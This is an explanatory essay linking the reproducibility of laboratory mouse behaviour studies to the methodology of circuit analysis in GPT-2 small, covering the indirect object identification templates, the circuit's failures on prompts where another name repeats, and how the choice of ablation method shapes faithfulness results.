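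One possible cause is the person handling the mice. Crabbe describes a separate set of records from Jeff Mogil's laboratory, where 12 experimenters had timed how quickly 8,034 mice of 40 genotypes pulled their tails out of hot water. The laboratory had also recorded the season, time of day, humidity, cage density and other conditions. When Mogil and Elissa Chesler analysed the records, they found that the best predictor of a mouse's response was the experimenter who tested it, closely followed by its genotype. They then tested 192 new mice with two experimenters and confirmed the effect. They could find it only because the laboratory had recorded details that most laboratories would have left out.

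Crabbe and Wahlsten compared strain averages from their own laboratories with published ones going back to the 1950s. For activity in an open arena, the older averages predicted about 90% of the variation among strains in the new data, which made activity at least as stable as brain weight. For the plus maze, averages from a 1993 study predicted only 37%, because three of the seven strains common to both datasets behaved very differently. Some strain differences therefore survived half a century of changing apparatus and others did not, and results from a single laboratory would not have shown which differences would last.

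### Why more animals can make things worse

*Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) explains the "standardisation fallacy", a term coined by the animal welfare researcher Hanno Würbel. Researchers standardise conditions to make their results reproducible. Standardisation reduces the scatter within a laboratory, but it also ties the result to that laboratory's conditions. No other laboratory can match these exactly, so a replication tests animals that have developed differently.

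Suppose a drug's average effect across all laboratories is $\mu$, and that the effect in individual laboratories varies around it with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Let $s$ be the standard error that comes from having a limited number of animals. If a study divides those animals equally among $k$ laboratories, the variance of its estimate around $\mu$ is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + s^2.$$

Using more animals reduces $s$ but not $\tau$, which an experimenter can't estimate from a single laboratory. If $\tau = 20$ and $s = 10$, a single laboratory would report a 95% confidence interval of about ±20, which would contain the true average only 62% of the time. Using four times as many animals would halve the interval, which would then contain the true average only 37% of the time. If the experimenter instead divided the original number of animals among four laboratories, an interval of ±20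 would contain the true average 83% of the time.

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, found the same pattern in simulations based on 440 published experiments, which covered 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Their main example was cooling the body after a stroke. Across 50 studies, cooling reduced the volume of damaged brain tissue by an average of 47.8%, which they took as the true effect. To simulate an experiment in one laboratory, they picked one of the studies at random and generated 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from its reported averages and scatter. To simulate an experiment in several laboratories, they kept the total at 24 animals but divided them among several of the studies. They repeated this 100,000 times.

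| Laboratories (24 animals in all) | Intervals containing the true effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Estimates from single laboratories ranged from a harmful effect to complete prevention of the damage, and larger samples made their confidence intervals less likely to contain the true effect. Adding laboratories made the intervals more likely to contain it, both for this treatment and for the other 12. For this treatment, most of the gain came from the second laboratory.

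The simulations are stronger evidence for testing in several laboratories than for blaming standardisation. The published studies differed in strain, surgical procedure and sometimes species as well as in housing, and Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that a planned study with one strain might show less variation. They also did not compare laboratories that standardise strictly with those that standardise loosely. A single laboratory that standardised less strictly might still not capture most of the differences between itself and other laboratories.

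### Varying conditions on purpose

Würbel and his colleagues had already tested whether one laboratory could get the benefit of several by varying its own conditions. Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009) describes their first attempt, a reanalysis by Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Würbel of published data on three mouse strains. The data came from three laboratories, two types of cage and three points in time, which the researchers treated as 18 replicates of one experiment. They found nearly ten times as many false positives (apparent strain differences that were not real) as expected by chance. When they instead drew the mice for each experiment from all the environments, false positives fell to the level expected by chance.

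After critics objected that the analysis was retrospective, the group ran four new experiments and found that varying just two factors made the results almost perfectly reproducible (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*). But the many measures of behaviour in such studies overlap, since a mouse at the edge of an arena can't be in its centre, and treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Other biologists later reanalysed the data allowing for this overlap and found no detectable advantage in varying the factors.

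The 2011 study was a harder test because it used six real laboratories. Each ordered 64 female mice, split equally between two common strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2. In the standardised half, all the mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material. In the varied half, some were 8 weeks old and others 16, and some had a shelter while others had climbing structures. The researchers took 29 measures from five behavioural tests.

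Varying the conditions helped only a little. Strain differences were more consistent across laboratories in the varied design, but the improvement was barely significant ($p = 0.049$), and it was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the position of the cages in the rack ($p = 0.076$). In both designs, strain differences still depended heavily on the laboratory, and some reversed direction. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice stretched forward to investigate the maze more often than C57BL/6 mice. In Munich they did so less often under the standardised design, and three other laboratories found no difference. But for most measures, the laboratory changed the size of the strain difference and not its direction.

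The result was probably weak because age and cage furniture weren't what made the laboratories differ. In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, six laboratories each mixed mice from five breeding sites, and their results agreed no better than with mice from one site, probably because the breeding site had little effect. An ecological experiment in 14 laboratories, described in *Genotypic variability enhances the reproducibility of an ecological study*, had more success. Deliberate variation can help only if researchers vary something that interacts with the effect under study, and they often don't know what that is.

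Recent studies show that the problem persists. Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory conditions matter*, distributed mice from the same litters among four laboratories and housed them either alone or in groups of four. They expected to learn which was better for the animals, but few effects of housing were consistent across laboratories. In a test of how long mice float motionless in water, housing significantly affected males at two sites, in opposite directions. Fighting wounded 55% of the group-housed males at one site and none at the others. Some reversals could be due to chance, because the study used many measures and had only about a dozen singly housed mice of each sex per site, but the laboratories differed too much overall for chance to explain everything.

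Mundinger and colleagues found somewhat better agreement between laboratories in experiments on insects. Three laboratories each repeated three experiments, on sawfly larvae, grasshoppers and flour beetles, which gave 12 results to compare. Ten of them (83%) agreed with the overall result on statistical significance, eight (66%) were compatible with the overall size of the effect, and seven (58%) met both conditions. These figures may overstate the agreement. Three of those seven came from the grasshopper experiment, in which every laboratory found no effect, although the original study had found one. Without the grasshoppers, only four of nine results met both conditions. The laboratory that had designed an experiment did no better than the laboratories new to it, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreements.

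### What standardisation buys

The case for standardising starts with noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, an experimenter needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

animals per group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a group. If $\sigma$ equals $\delta$, that means 16 animals per group. If stricter conditions reduce $\sigma$ by 30%, eight are enough. Using fewer animals is an ethical goal as well as a financial one. Voelkl and colleagues reply that a small experiment saves no animals if other laboratories have to repeat it because its result holds only locally. But their own simulations show that variation can be unaffordable for very small studies. With 12 animals in total, going from one laboratory to three raised the share of missed effects from 30% to 36%.

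Standardisation also makes it easier to identify causes. If two groups differ in both age and genotype, either factor could explain a difference in their behaviour.

Experimenters can keep much of this advantage while varying conditions. In the varied half of their 2011 study, Richter and colleagues divided each laboratory's mice into four blocks. Within a block, both strains were the same age, had the same cage furniture and lived in neighbouring cages, so the comparison between them was still fair. If age reduces activity equally in both strains, its effect cancels out of every comparison. Only an interaction, such as age slowing one strain more than the other, adds noise to the estimate of the strain difference, and experimenters need to know about such interactions.

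Conditions also don't always matter much. The 3R Research Foundation Switzerland reports on an earlier three-laboratory study of mouse behaviour in which the laboratory accounted for an average of only 5.2% of the total variance, though the researchers had matched little besides the cages, lighting schedule and tests. That figure includes shifts that affect all strains alike, so it doesn't measure how often strain differences changed. But it suggests that elaborate matching may add little.

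With a fixed number of animals, an experimenter has to trade precision against range. Studying one condition gives the most precise answer about that condition, while spreading the animals over several gives a less precise answer that applies more widely. An experimenter looking for any sign that a gene does something may reasonably begin with one condition, but anyone deciding whether to try a drug in people needs results from several. Planners of large animal studies now often combine the two approaches. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) recommends a central protocol but warns against harmonising everything. One sepsis project, described in *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* (2026), uses the same mice, supplies and procedures in every laboratory but leaves differences in buildings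 and staff uncontrolled to avoid the standardisation fallacy.

These studies only partly support Wimsatt's prediction about the direction of the errors, because holding the environment constant can make a part look either more or less important than it is. False differences between strains exaggerate the effect of genes. But Crabbe warns that a single standard condition can also hide a real genetic effect, which nobody will find if every laboratory adopts that condition. In the table of fly survival, researchers who tested only at an intermediate temperature where the two curves cross would conclude that genotype made no difference.

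### How far the comparison with networks goes

Lewontin's argument applies almost unchanged to circuits. An attention head's contribution to the logit difference takes the place of larval survival, and the prompts and replacement values take the place of temperature. Two heads can swap ranks between one kind of prompt and another, as A and B did. Their average contributions then depend on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included.

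The warning about sample size also applies to prompts. Adding a thousand prompts from the same template is like adding a thousand mice in the same laboratory. It makes the average for that template very precise but provides no information about other templates.

The case for standardising is much weaker for networks, however. A network with fixed weights gives the same logits each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no counterpart to the variation among identical mice. Testing more prompts takes some computing time but no animals. Holding things constant still makes causal comparisons cleaner, but researchers can do this within matched pairs. A prompt and its corrupted version differ only in the detail under study, so they form a block of two. Researchers can vary everything else from one pair to the next.

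A network is also unaffected by earlier tests, because running a prompt through it leaves its weights unchanged. Richter's mice met an unfamiliar object in an arena they had explored the day before, and nobody could give them the second test without the first. The unchanged weights also make it easier to trace a discrepancy to its source. Crabbe and his colleagues never learned what was different about Edmonton, but someone who finds that a circuit works on one prompt and fails on another can change the first prompt into the second a word at a time and see where the circuit stops working.

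Networks are harder to study than mice in another respect. Temperature runs along a single scale, so measurements at three points give a rough idea of the curve between them. Prompts have no such order, so a circuit's faithfulness on two templates does not tell us what to expect from a third. We also can't try every prompt, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ prompts of only ten tokens. Biologists can't observe every environment either, as *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* concedes, but they often know the range of temperatures in which an animal lives.

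Without a list of possible inputs, it isn't clear what an average over them means. *Diversity and its causes*, a discussion of Lewontin's work, describes the same problem in biology. An analysis of variance could weight environments equally, by the researcher's interests, or by how often they occur. Equal weights make no sense for a language model, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish. Actual frequencies vary among users and change over time. That leaves weighting by the researcher's interests, so two careful teams can study the same behaviour in the same network, choose different prompts, and correctly report different averages.

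## Choosing the prompts: what templates hold constant

Circuit researchers usually generate their prompts from templates. The standard example is the study of IOI in GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues, who wrote 15 templates. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), published four years later, uses the same 15. A typical template is "Then, B and A went to the [PLACE]. B gave a [OBJECT] to", where A and B stand for names. B is the subject, and A is the indirect object, whose name should come next. A program fills the slots at random, taking names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of common words. Each template also has a version that introduces the two people in the opposite order.

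GPT-2 small does well on these prompts. Besides the mean logit difference of 3.56, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their explanation is among the most detailed of any language model's behaviour, and part of it depends on a feature that stayed the same in all their prompts.

### Three steps and 26 heads

Wang and colleagues propose that the model carries out a simple algorithm. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it goes as follows:

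1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Three classes of attention heads do most of the computation. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a heavy weight. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) read the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the *name mover heads*, which copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal shifts their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

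The other four classes support this process, duplicate it or work against it.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The token after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Signal the same repetition, using the record that the previous token heads left |
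| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Copy the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The third column is part of the circuit's definition. Wang and colleagues include each head only at the position where they found it working and ablate it everywhere else.

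They tested many of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, for example, they calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They acknowledged that they left the MLPs running throughout without studying them closely, and that they did not work out exactly how the induction heads' signal gets used.

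### Why researchers use templates

Researchers have good reasons for using such uniform prompts, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the most general one. Researchers have a better chance of finding a single algorithm if they define the behaviour clearly, because a model may use several algorithms on prompts for a vague behaviour, and the resulting mixture of circuits is hard to interpret. The paper studies one task at a time because reverse-engineering a language model's behaviour on all possible text was not feasible at the time.

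Templates also make it easy to produce matched pairs of prompts. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, copies one component's output from the first run into the second (or the reverse), and sees how the answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping words instead of using the older method of adding random noise to the model's representation of them. A prompt with a swapped word is one the model could ordinarily receive, and unlike a prompt corrupted with noise, it has a definite answer of its own.

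The way Wang and colleagues examined the S-inhibition heads shows how much matched prompts can reveal. These heads might steer the name movers away from a particular name ("not John") or from a particular place ("not the fourth word"). In any single prompt, the two signals point to the same word. The researchers therefore generated altered prompts in which the names changed, or the order of the names, or both, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these into the original runs. Let $p$ be 1 if the place signal is the original one and −1 if it points to Mary's place instead. Let $t$ be 1 if the name signal is the original one, 0 if it refers to some unrelated name and −1 if it refers to Mary. The results fit the formula

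$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

The place matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Researchers could not have learned this from unrelated sentences, and they also needed templates that varied both the names and their order. If the indirect object had always come first, the place signal would have been the same in every prompt, and comparing the prompts would not have revealed it.

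Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the corresponding limitation in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will not find components that register that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because those facts are the same in both prompts. Wang and colleagues compared each IOI prompt with one that had three different names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Their method could therefore find heads that respond to one name repeating as opposed to none, but it could not show what happens when two names repeat.

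Many methods also need the prompts to line up position by position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ensures that a prompt and its corrupted version have the same number of tokens, because some of its algorithms subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, places and objects for a similar reason. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) distinguish full alignment, in which all prompts come from one template, from partial alignment, in which only certain roles correspond. The IOI templates are partially aligned because they differ in length but share five positions: the indirect object, the subject's first mention, the token after it, the subject's second mention and the end.

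Haklay and colleagues relax this requirement by labeling stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, however many tokens each takes up. Researchers can then add up scores by role across prompts of different lengths, which allows more natural wording. But the prompts must still contain the same roles in the same order, so using the method would not by itself have led researchers to include a prompt in which an extra name repeats.

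The last reason is convenience. An IOI prompt has one right name and one wrong name, so a computer can score 100,000 of them without anyone judging whether a continuation makes sense.

### What the 15 templates have in common

The IOI templates vary more than they might seem to. Some begin with "Then", others with "When", "While" or "After". Two of them contain no gift at all: the two people have an argument, and one of them "said to" the other. But every prompt that they generate has these properties:

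- It names exactly two people, each with a one-token name.
- It introduces them side by side, with "and" between them.
- Exactly one of the names occurs again, once.
- That name belongs to the person who gives or speaks, and it is the last name in the prompt.
- The prompt ends with "to".

In Wang and colleagues' templates, the repeated name is always also the giver's name and the last one mentioned, so several different rules lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues state two of them. They introduce the task by saying that the solution is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, but the algorithm they attribute to the model removes the names that occur more than once.

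The next table compares the algorithm with two alternatives. In each row, John is the giver at the end and the correct answer is Mary.

| Names in order | Remove repeated names | Choose the less frequent name | Choose the name that isn't the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John, Mary, John, John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John, Mary, Mary, John | Nothing left | Tie | Mary |
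| John, Mary, Mary, Mary, John | Nothing left | John | Mary |

The original templates (with the first two names in either order) can produce only the first row, where all three rules succeed. More prompts from these templates would not distinguish the rules, just as more measurements at $e = 1$ could not distinguish $y = s$ from $y = s \times e$.

Wang and colleagues had evidence for the second step of the algorithm beyond the model's answers, since they had found heads that detect repetition. But they had only seen those heads act on the last name in the prompt, which was the only name that ever repeated. The same heads could equally serve a rule that checks where the last name occurred earlier and avoids that position. Testing which rule is closer to what the model does required prompts that repeat the other name.

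### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues did this themselves. They reasoned that if the model relies on repetition to identify the subject, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They inserted an unrelated sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence introducing John and Mary and the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%.

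To check whether any extra sentence would confuse a small model, the researchers used the same sentences with John's name in place of Mary's, so that John occurred three times and Mary once. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the damage came from repeating Mary's name.

This was a successful prediction, although Wang and colleagues concede that a person could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. The result also counts against reading the algorithm literally. If the model had removed both names, it should have had no preference, yet it still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of the prompts. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They left this pattern for others to investigate because it was absent from both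 their original prompts and their reference prompts.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on two new kinds of prompts. In DoubleIO prompts the indirect object's name occurs twice, as often as the subject's, and in TripleIO prompts it occurs three times. The last column of the table gives the simpler measure of faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

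| Prompts | Full model | Isolated circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's logit difference falls by 39% on DoubleIO and by 65% on TripleIO. The model's DoubleIO logit difference is still well above the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured with the same number of repetitions, so the wording probably matters too. The circuit's logit difference hardly changes, and is slightly higher on TripleIO than on the original prompts. On TripleIO, the model's logit difference of 1.227 makes the right name about 3.4 times as probable as the wrong one, while the circuit's 3.174 makes it about 24 times as probable. The circuit therefore describes GPT-2 small less accurately on the new prompts, because it doesn't reproduce the model's difficulty with them. Someone who looked only at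 the circuit's scores would miss this and conclude that it handles the new prompts very well.

### How the circuit outperforms the model

Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", after the standard label for the subject's second mention. It follows from the positions at which the circuit's heads act. Take the prompt in which Mary has a good day:

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond at the second "Mary" and again at the second "John". Both places in the residual stream now carry a signal that the name has occurred before.
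2. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to both places and collect both signals. The name movers get steered away from Mary as well as from John, and the model's preference for Mary weakens.
3. In the isolated circuit, the heads that detect repetition are intact only at the second "John". At the second "Mary" the researcher has replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats.
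4. The S-inhibition heads therefore find just one clear signal of repetition, at the second "John". They steer the name movers away from him alone, and the circuit answers "Mary" with almost its usual confidence.

By cutting out the circuit the way they did, researchers unintentionally solved, in effect, the hard part of the problem, which is deciding which of two repeated names to avoid. On the original templates, "detect repetition at the subject's second mention" and "detect repetition wherever it occurs" describe the same behaviour, because the subject's second mention is the only repetition. Wang and colleagues chose the narrower description, and on the new prompts the two descriptions no longer match the same behaviour.

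So the constant entered the explanation in two places: the algorithm and the list of positions that defines the circuit. The algorithm removes repeated names but has no rule for what to do if every name is repeated. The constant is harder to see in the list, and it could remain there after the algorithm was repaired. A researcher could reword the algorithm as "avoid the name that repeated most recently" and still have a circuit that ignores every repetition but one.

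### Did the circuit generalize?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, even to prompts on which the stated algorithm should fail. They searched for circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts and found that the new circuits reuse all the heads of the original and add some connections that bring in further input. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. GPT-2 small therefore does not appear to switch to a different circuit when a second name repeats.

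The same results can be read less favourably. An explanation of a behaviour should predict how the behaviour changes with the input. On DoubleIO prompts, the algorithm predicts that the model will have no preference and the isolated circuit predicts a strong one, but the model's actual preference is between the two. High edge overlap doesn't resolve this, because it counts the connections that two circuits share and doesn't measure the information passing through them. On DoubleIO prompts, 92% of the connections are the same, but the logit difference drops by more than a third.

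These readings are compatible if "the circuit" can mean both a list of the heads that matter for IOI and a procedure for computing the answer. The list passed a test it could have failed, while the procedure holds when one name repeats but needs correcting when two do. Wang and colleagues defined their task by their templates and reported the prompts that caused trouble, so it would be unfair to say they claimed more than they had shown. Other people overstate the result when they shorten it to "GPT-2 small solves IOI by removing the repeated name", much as geneticists shorten theirs to "the gene for" a trait.

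The test results also suggest a possible better algorithm, in which every repetition counts against a name and repetition of the final name counts most. The model would then still favour Mary, but less strongly the more her name was repeated. This rule fits the averages, but so would others.

### Words that are not interchangeable

Templates also simplify the parts of the prompt that vary. A researcher who fills the slots at random assumes that the names and objects are interchangeable. This too is contextual simplification, because it treats part of the environment as random.

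The choice of names, at least, affects the model's performance. The blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, by ronakrm, describes running GPT-2 small on all of the roughly nine million prompts that the templates can produce with the subject's name first. The model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one in 1.35% of them. Many of these errors involved particular pairs of names. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the mean logit difference was 0.02, close to zero, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa gave something to anyone else. Two larger models in the GPT-2 family made this error in well under 0.1% of the prompts, and ronakrm found no obvious pattern in their errors.

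Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report the most striking result about objects in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight different objects. When the object was "the keys", the model failed 93.3% of the time, against 7.5% for the other seven. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when they regenerated the prompts with other random choices. But their test was stricter than Wang and colleagues', because the model had to produce the right name as its next word from its whole vocabulary. It did so on 79.7% of prompts, which is therefore not comparable with the 99.3% figure. People often give keys to someone the sentence hasn't named, so "gave the keys to" may lead the model to continue with "the". In that case the object would affect whether the model names anyone, but not which of the two names it prefers.

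Zhang and colleagues show that the object can affect that preference too. Out of 100,000 prompts, they collected 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. When they replaced the rest of the model with averages, the IOI circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong, so the circuit gave the correct answer on most of the model's errors. They then restored, at selected positions, some of the heads that Wang and colleagues had left out, until the enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the errors in a new set of prompts.

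This recovered 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. To test whether the object played a part, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the restored heads draw from the object's position with what the same heads would have drawn from "snack". The right answer returned in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated this while holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to act partly through the same heads that steer the name movers away from the subject. It is not known which property of the object is responsible. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so these results don't undermine the account of how the model usually succeeds, but they show that the words in the slots affect the computation in ways that the three-step algorithm leaves out.

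### Deciding what to vary first

The trouble with repeated names was predictable from the templates and the algorithm alone. To find such problems in another study, a researcher can list what every prompt has in common, mark the items that the explanation relies on, and vary those first. For IOI, part of the list might look like this.

| Every prompt has this | Does the explanation rely on it? | How to vary it |
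|---|---|---|
| Only one name repeats | Yes. Step 2 removes repeated names. | Repeat the other name |
| There are two people | Yes. Step 3 assumes that one name is left. | Add a third person |
| The giver's name is the repeated one | Yes. Repetition stands in for the role of giver. | Use a pronoun: "Mary and John went to the store, and he gave a drink to" |
| Names are one token long | Partly. The heads that detect repetition match single tokens. | Use names that the model splits into fragments |
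| "And" joins the two names | No. | Introduce the people in separate sentences |

The pronoun prompt is a useful test because no name repeats in it. The algorithm would leave both Mary and John as candidates, so if the model still gave Mary a higher probability than John, it would have to be using something other than this algorithm. For the second row, Rai and colleagues compared circuits for two-person and three-person prompts as part of a larger set of transfer tests.

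Heimersheim and Nanda similarly advise using narrow sets of prompts for exploring, since small differences make it easier to tell what each component responds to. To confirm a hypothesis, they advise a wide set that varies every variable in the hypothesised circuit. But a researcher may not recognise that something the prompts hold constant is a variable. The three-step algorithm leaves out the number of names that repeat, because that number was always one in the original prompts. Listing the constants before looking at the explanation makes such a variable easier to spot.

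The procedure ranks items by priority but can't guarantee that the unmarked ones are harmless. Based on the algorithm alone, the object would rank near the bottom, even though it sometimes changes which name scores higher. For words that fill slots, an easier check is to report results separately for each object, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. This requires no new prompts, because the researcher has already run the model on prompts containing each object.

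## Choosing the values that replace removed parts

A circuit has an outer environment, the prompts, and an inner one, the rest of the network. When researchers ablate the inner environment, they have to choose values to replace its outputs. Zero is one such choice, and later layers process it like any other value. The choice can determine whether a circuit passes the test, and sometimes which components belong in it.

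### Four ways to replace an output

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which deletes its term from the residual stream. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference distribution. Resample ablation substitutes its output on a single prompt from that distribution, either drawn at random or matched to the original prompt. The matched version is often called counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation, proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), substitutes the constant that changes the model's predictions least.

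Both of the usual forms of Wimsatt's contextual simplification appear here: mean ablation makes a circuit's surroundings constant, and resample ablation makes them random.

To see what each method removes, we can split a component's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = c + v(x).$$

Here $c$ is the average output over the reference distribution and $v(x)$ is the remainder, which depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes $v(x)$ and keeps $c$. Resample ablation also keeps $c$ but replaces $v(x)$ with $v(x')$, the remainder from another prompt.

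Suppose a head outputs a single number, which the model adds to one of its scores. On four equally common prompts the head outputs 6, 8, 8 and 18, so $c$ is 10 and $v$ is −4, −2, −2 and 8. A second head outputs 10 on all four. The table shows the average size of the change in the score when a researcher ablates each head, using the same four prompts as the reference distribution.

| Method | Replacement value | Damage, varying head | Damage, constant head |
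|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Resample | Output on a random prompt | 4.5 | 0 |
| Optimal | 8 for the varying head, 10 for the constant one | 3 | 0 |

With zero ablation, the two heads look equally important. With any of the other methods, the constant head appears to do nothing.

The best constant for the varying head is 8, not the mean, because the single output of 18 pulls the mean up. The mean would be best if we measured damage by squaring the changes before averaging them.

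Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. In the example, always using 6 would do damage of 4, always using 8 would do 3, and always using 18 would do 8. Resampling uses 6 a quarter of the time, 8 half the time and 18 a quarter of the time, so its damage is the average of 4, 3, 3 and 8, which is 4.5. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so resampling can't do less damage than the best of these three values.

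### Contributions that never vary

The constant head illustrates the main limitation of mean and resample ablation. If a component's output is the same on the prompts under study and throughout the reference distribution, these methods replace it with an identical value, so the measured damage is zero however much the model depends on the component. Optimal ablation has the same limitation, because the component's usual output is one of the constants available as a replacement.

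This also affects tests of faithfulness, because every ablated component outside the circuit still supplies its constant part during the test. Researchers may therefore attribute to the circuit alone an effect that the rest of the network helped produce. Wimsatt's account predicts errors in this direction.

The reference distribution determines what counts as constant. A head might output 1 if a name has occurred twice and 0 otherwise. It would always output 1 on IOI prompts, so its mean over those prompts would also be 1, and replacing its output with that mean would still signal the repetition. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking their means over prompts with three different names. The head would output 0 on those prompts, so ablating it would remove the signal.

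Wang and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each template. A given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so averaging across templates would have mixed the grammatical information they wanted to preserve. The ablated components still carry the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name should come next. The 87% reported for the circuit therefore measures how well it chooses between two names when the rest of the network already supplies a sentence of the right form. It is little evidence of how GPT-2 small recognises that form. The narrower question is reasonable to study, but readers can't tell from the phrase "the circuit for IOI" which question the researchers asked.

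### What zero ablation removes

Zero ablation can reveal constant contributions, and it needs no reference distribution. But zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose output is normally around 10. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a fixed offset.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for an attention head's output. GPT-2's attention layers add a fixed vector, called a bias, to the sum of their heads' outputs. An engineer could subtract the constant part of a head's output and add it to the bias without changing the function the network computes. A head whose output was constant would then output zero, so zero-ablating it would have no effect.

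Researchers still use zero ablation, including on much larger models. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed the outputs of about five to ten heads to test whether those heads mattered for reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0, from as high as 66.2. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing trivia heads raised two scores and slightly lowered the other two. The small model may use its trivia heads to reason, or its later layers may fail without the offset those heads usually add. Mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations, because it leaves the offset in place.

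### When the replacement does the damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model's predictions. In *deletion*, the model loses information about the prompt. In *spoofing*, the replacement adds misleading information. The model may treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays is a clear case of spoofing. Miller and colleagues tested it on prompts with three possible answers: football, baseball and basketball. When they replaced every component in the model with its mean, the model got about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. When they instead used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because it now had information about the wrong athlete. The circuit also fell to 0% with these replacements,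 although it had done far better with means. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original study, which was looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

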